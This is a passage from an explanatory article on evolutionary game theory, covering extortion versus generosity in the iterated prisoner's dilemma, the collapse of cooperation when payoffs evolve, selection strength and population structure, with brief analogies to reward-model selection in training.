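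| Extortioner | 0 | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Generous player | 0.31 | 2 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Defector | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

The extortioner beats the generous player in a direct contest, by 0.92 to 0.31. But in a population of N players where only one is generous, that player earns 0.31 per game, while the extortioners, who mostly meet each other, average only 0.92/(N − 1) each. The generous player is therefore ahead in any population larger than four, which is why extortion can succeed in very small populations but not in large ones.

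Extortion cannot fully replace unconditional cooperation either. In a large population with only these two strategies, extortioners spread until they make up a third of it. At that point both types earn 1.6 per round, less than the 2 everyone earned before the extortioners arrived.

Stewart and Plotkin simulated a population of 100 players that started with extortion, at a selection strength of σ = 1, and generous strategies took over. When they allowed every strategy that depends on the last round, the population spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance. Their mathematical conditions for robustness assume weak selection, but generous strategies were also favoured in simulations of strong selection. Whether extortion succeeded therefore depended more on population size than on the strength of selection.

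*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion cannot be the final outcome in a single population but can still help it move from defection to cooperation. An unconditional cooperator loses 1 per round among defectors but earns 0.8 among extortioners. Extortion has much better prospects if the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, because extortioners then never meet each other.

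*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### When payoffs evolve too

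Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let mutations change the benefits and costs of cooperation as well as the players' strategies. They assumed that a larger benefit always comes with a larger cost:

B = 1.25C + 1.75

The simulations began with B = 3, C = 1 and a largely cooperative population. Among cooperators, selection favours a mutation that raises the net gain B − C because it increases payoffs immediately. When C has risen to 10, B is 14.25 and mutual cooperation yields 4.25 instead of 2. But the ratio B/C has fallen from 3 to 1.43, and strategies that sustain cooperation become harder to find as this ratio falls. Defection eventually took over, and the average payoff often declined even though mutual cooperation would have yielded more than ever.

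This collapse also occurred under weak selection, with N times σ around 1. It depended on the link between benefit and cost, and cooperation survived when mutations could raise the benefit without raising the cost. As in population-based training, selection favored an immediate improvement that later did harm.

### When strong selection removes exploiters

Strong selection amplifies any advantage a strategy has in the current population. The next table shows the chance that one defector takes over a population of 100 when the other 99 either all cooperate unconditionally or all play the generous strategy above.

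| σ | Among unconditional cooperators | Among generous players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6% | 0.65% |
| 1 | 64% | practically 0 |

Stronger selection helps a defector when the residents of a population let it exploit them, because it then earns more than they do. If the residents respond to its behaviour, the defector earns less than they do and stronger selection eliminates it.

Strong selection lets cooperators be more forgiving. With B = 3 and C = 1 in a large population, Stewart and Plotkin's formulas imply that a generous strategy can forgive up to 67% of defections under strong selection and still resist every rival, compared with about 29% under weak selection. A rare newcomer that does badly disappears quickly under strong selection, but under weak selection it may become common by luck and then gain by cooperating with its own kind while exploiting the residents.

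Stewart and Plotkin proved that strategies that always defect against their own kind can be robust under strong selection but not under weak selection. Strong selection therefore protects whichever population is established, cooperators or exploiters, from the other.

### How general these results are

Results for weak selection apply to many ways of updating strategies, but only approximately. In *Universality of weak selection*, Wu, Altrock and colleagues (2010) compared models in which players imitate each other with models in which they reproduce according to fitness. To first order in the selection intensity σ, the chance that a new strategy takes over has the same form in all the usual models, once σ is rescaled. To second order, the imitation models still agree with each other, but the reproduction models can differ.

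Even the first-order result requires small payoff differences to have a proportional effect. If players respond to the cube of the difference, small differences hardly matter and the one-third rule generally fails. A researcher who uses the rule therefore needs to know both that selection is weak and how players respond to small differences.

Population structure can change which strategy wins. McAvoy and Wakeley (2022), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, studied populations in which players interact only with their neighbours. In the donation game under weak selection, cooperation is favoured if

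k(B − C) − C > B

where k measures how much extra weight the structure gives to meetings between players of the same type. With k = 1, cooperation can never be favoured. With k = 3, it is favoured whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. The value of k depends on the network, the mutation rate and the way players update their strategies. When cooperators divide one fixed benefit among all their neighbours, a single k is no longer enough, because players with different numbers of neighbours face different payoffs.

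The effect of population structure can also depend on the strength of selection. *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder* (Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita, 2015) found that weaker selection generally favoured fairness, as in Rand and colleagues' work. Whether players interacted locally or globally made no significant difference under weak selection. Under stronger selection, local interaction led to fairer strategies, which partly offset the loss of fairness. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) concludes that such details often change outcomes qualitatively, and that models in this field lack generality.

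Evolutionary games differ from most training pipelines mainly in how scores are set. A reward model gives an answer the same score whatever other answers are in the pool, so choosing higher-scoring answers cannot lower the average proxy score. Roca and colleagues note that selection never reduces average fitness when fitness is fixed in this way. In a game, selection can reduce the average because each strategy's payoff depends on the other strategies present. In the donation game, defectors outscore the cooperators around them at every step, but as they take over, the average payoff falls from 2 to 0. This happens even though the payoffs contain no measurement error, and stronger selection only makes the decline faster.
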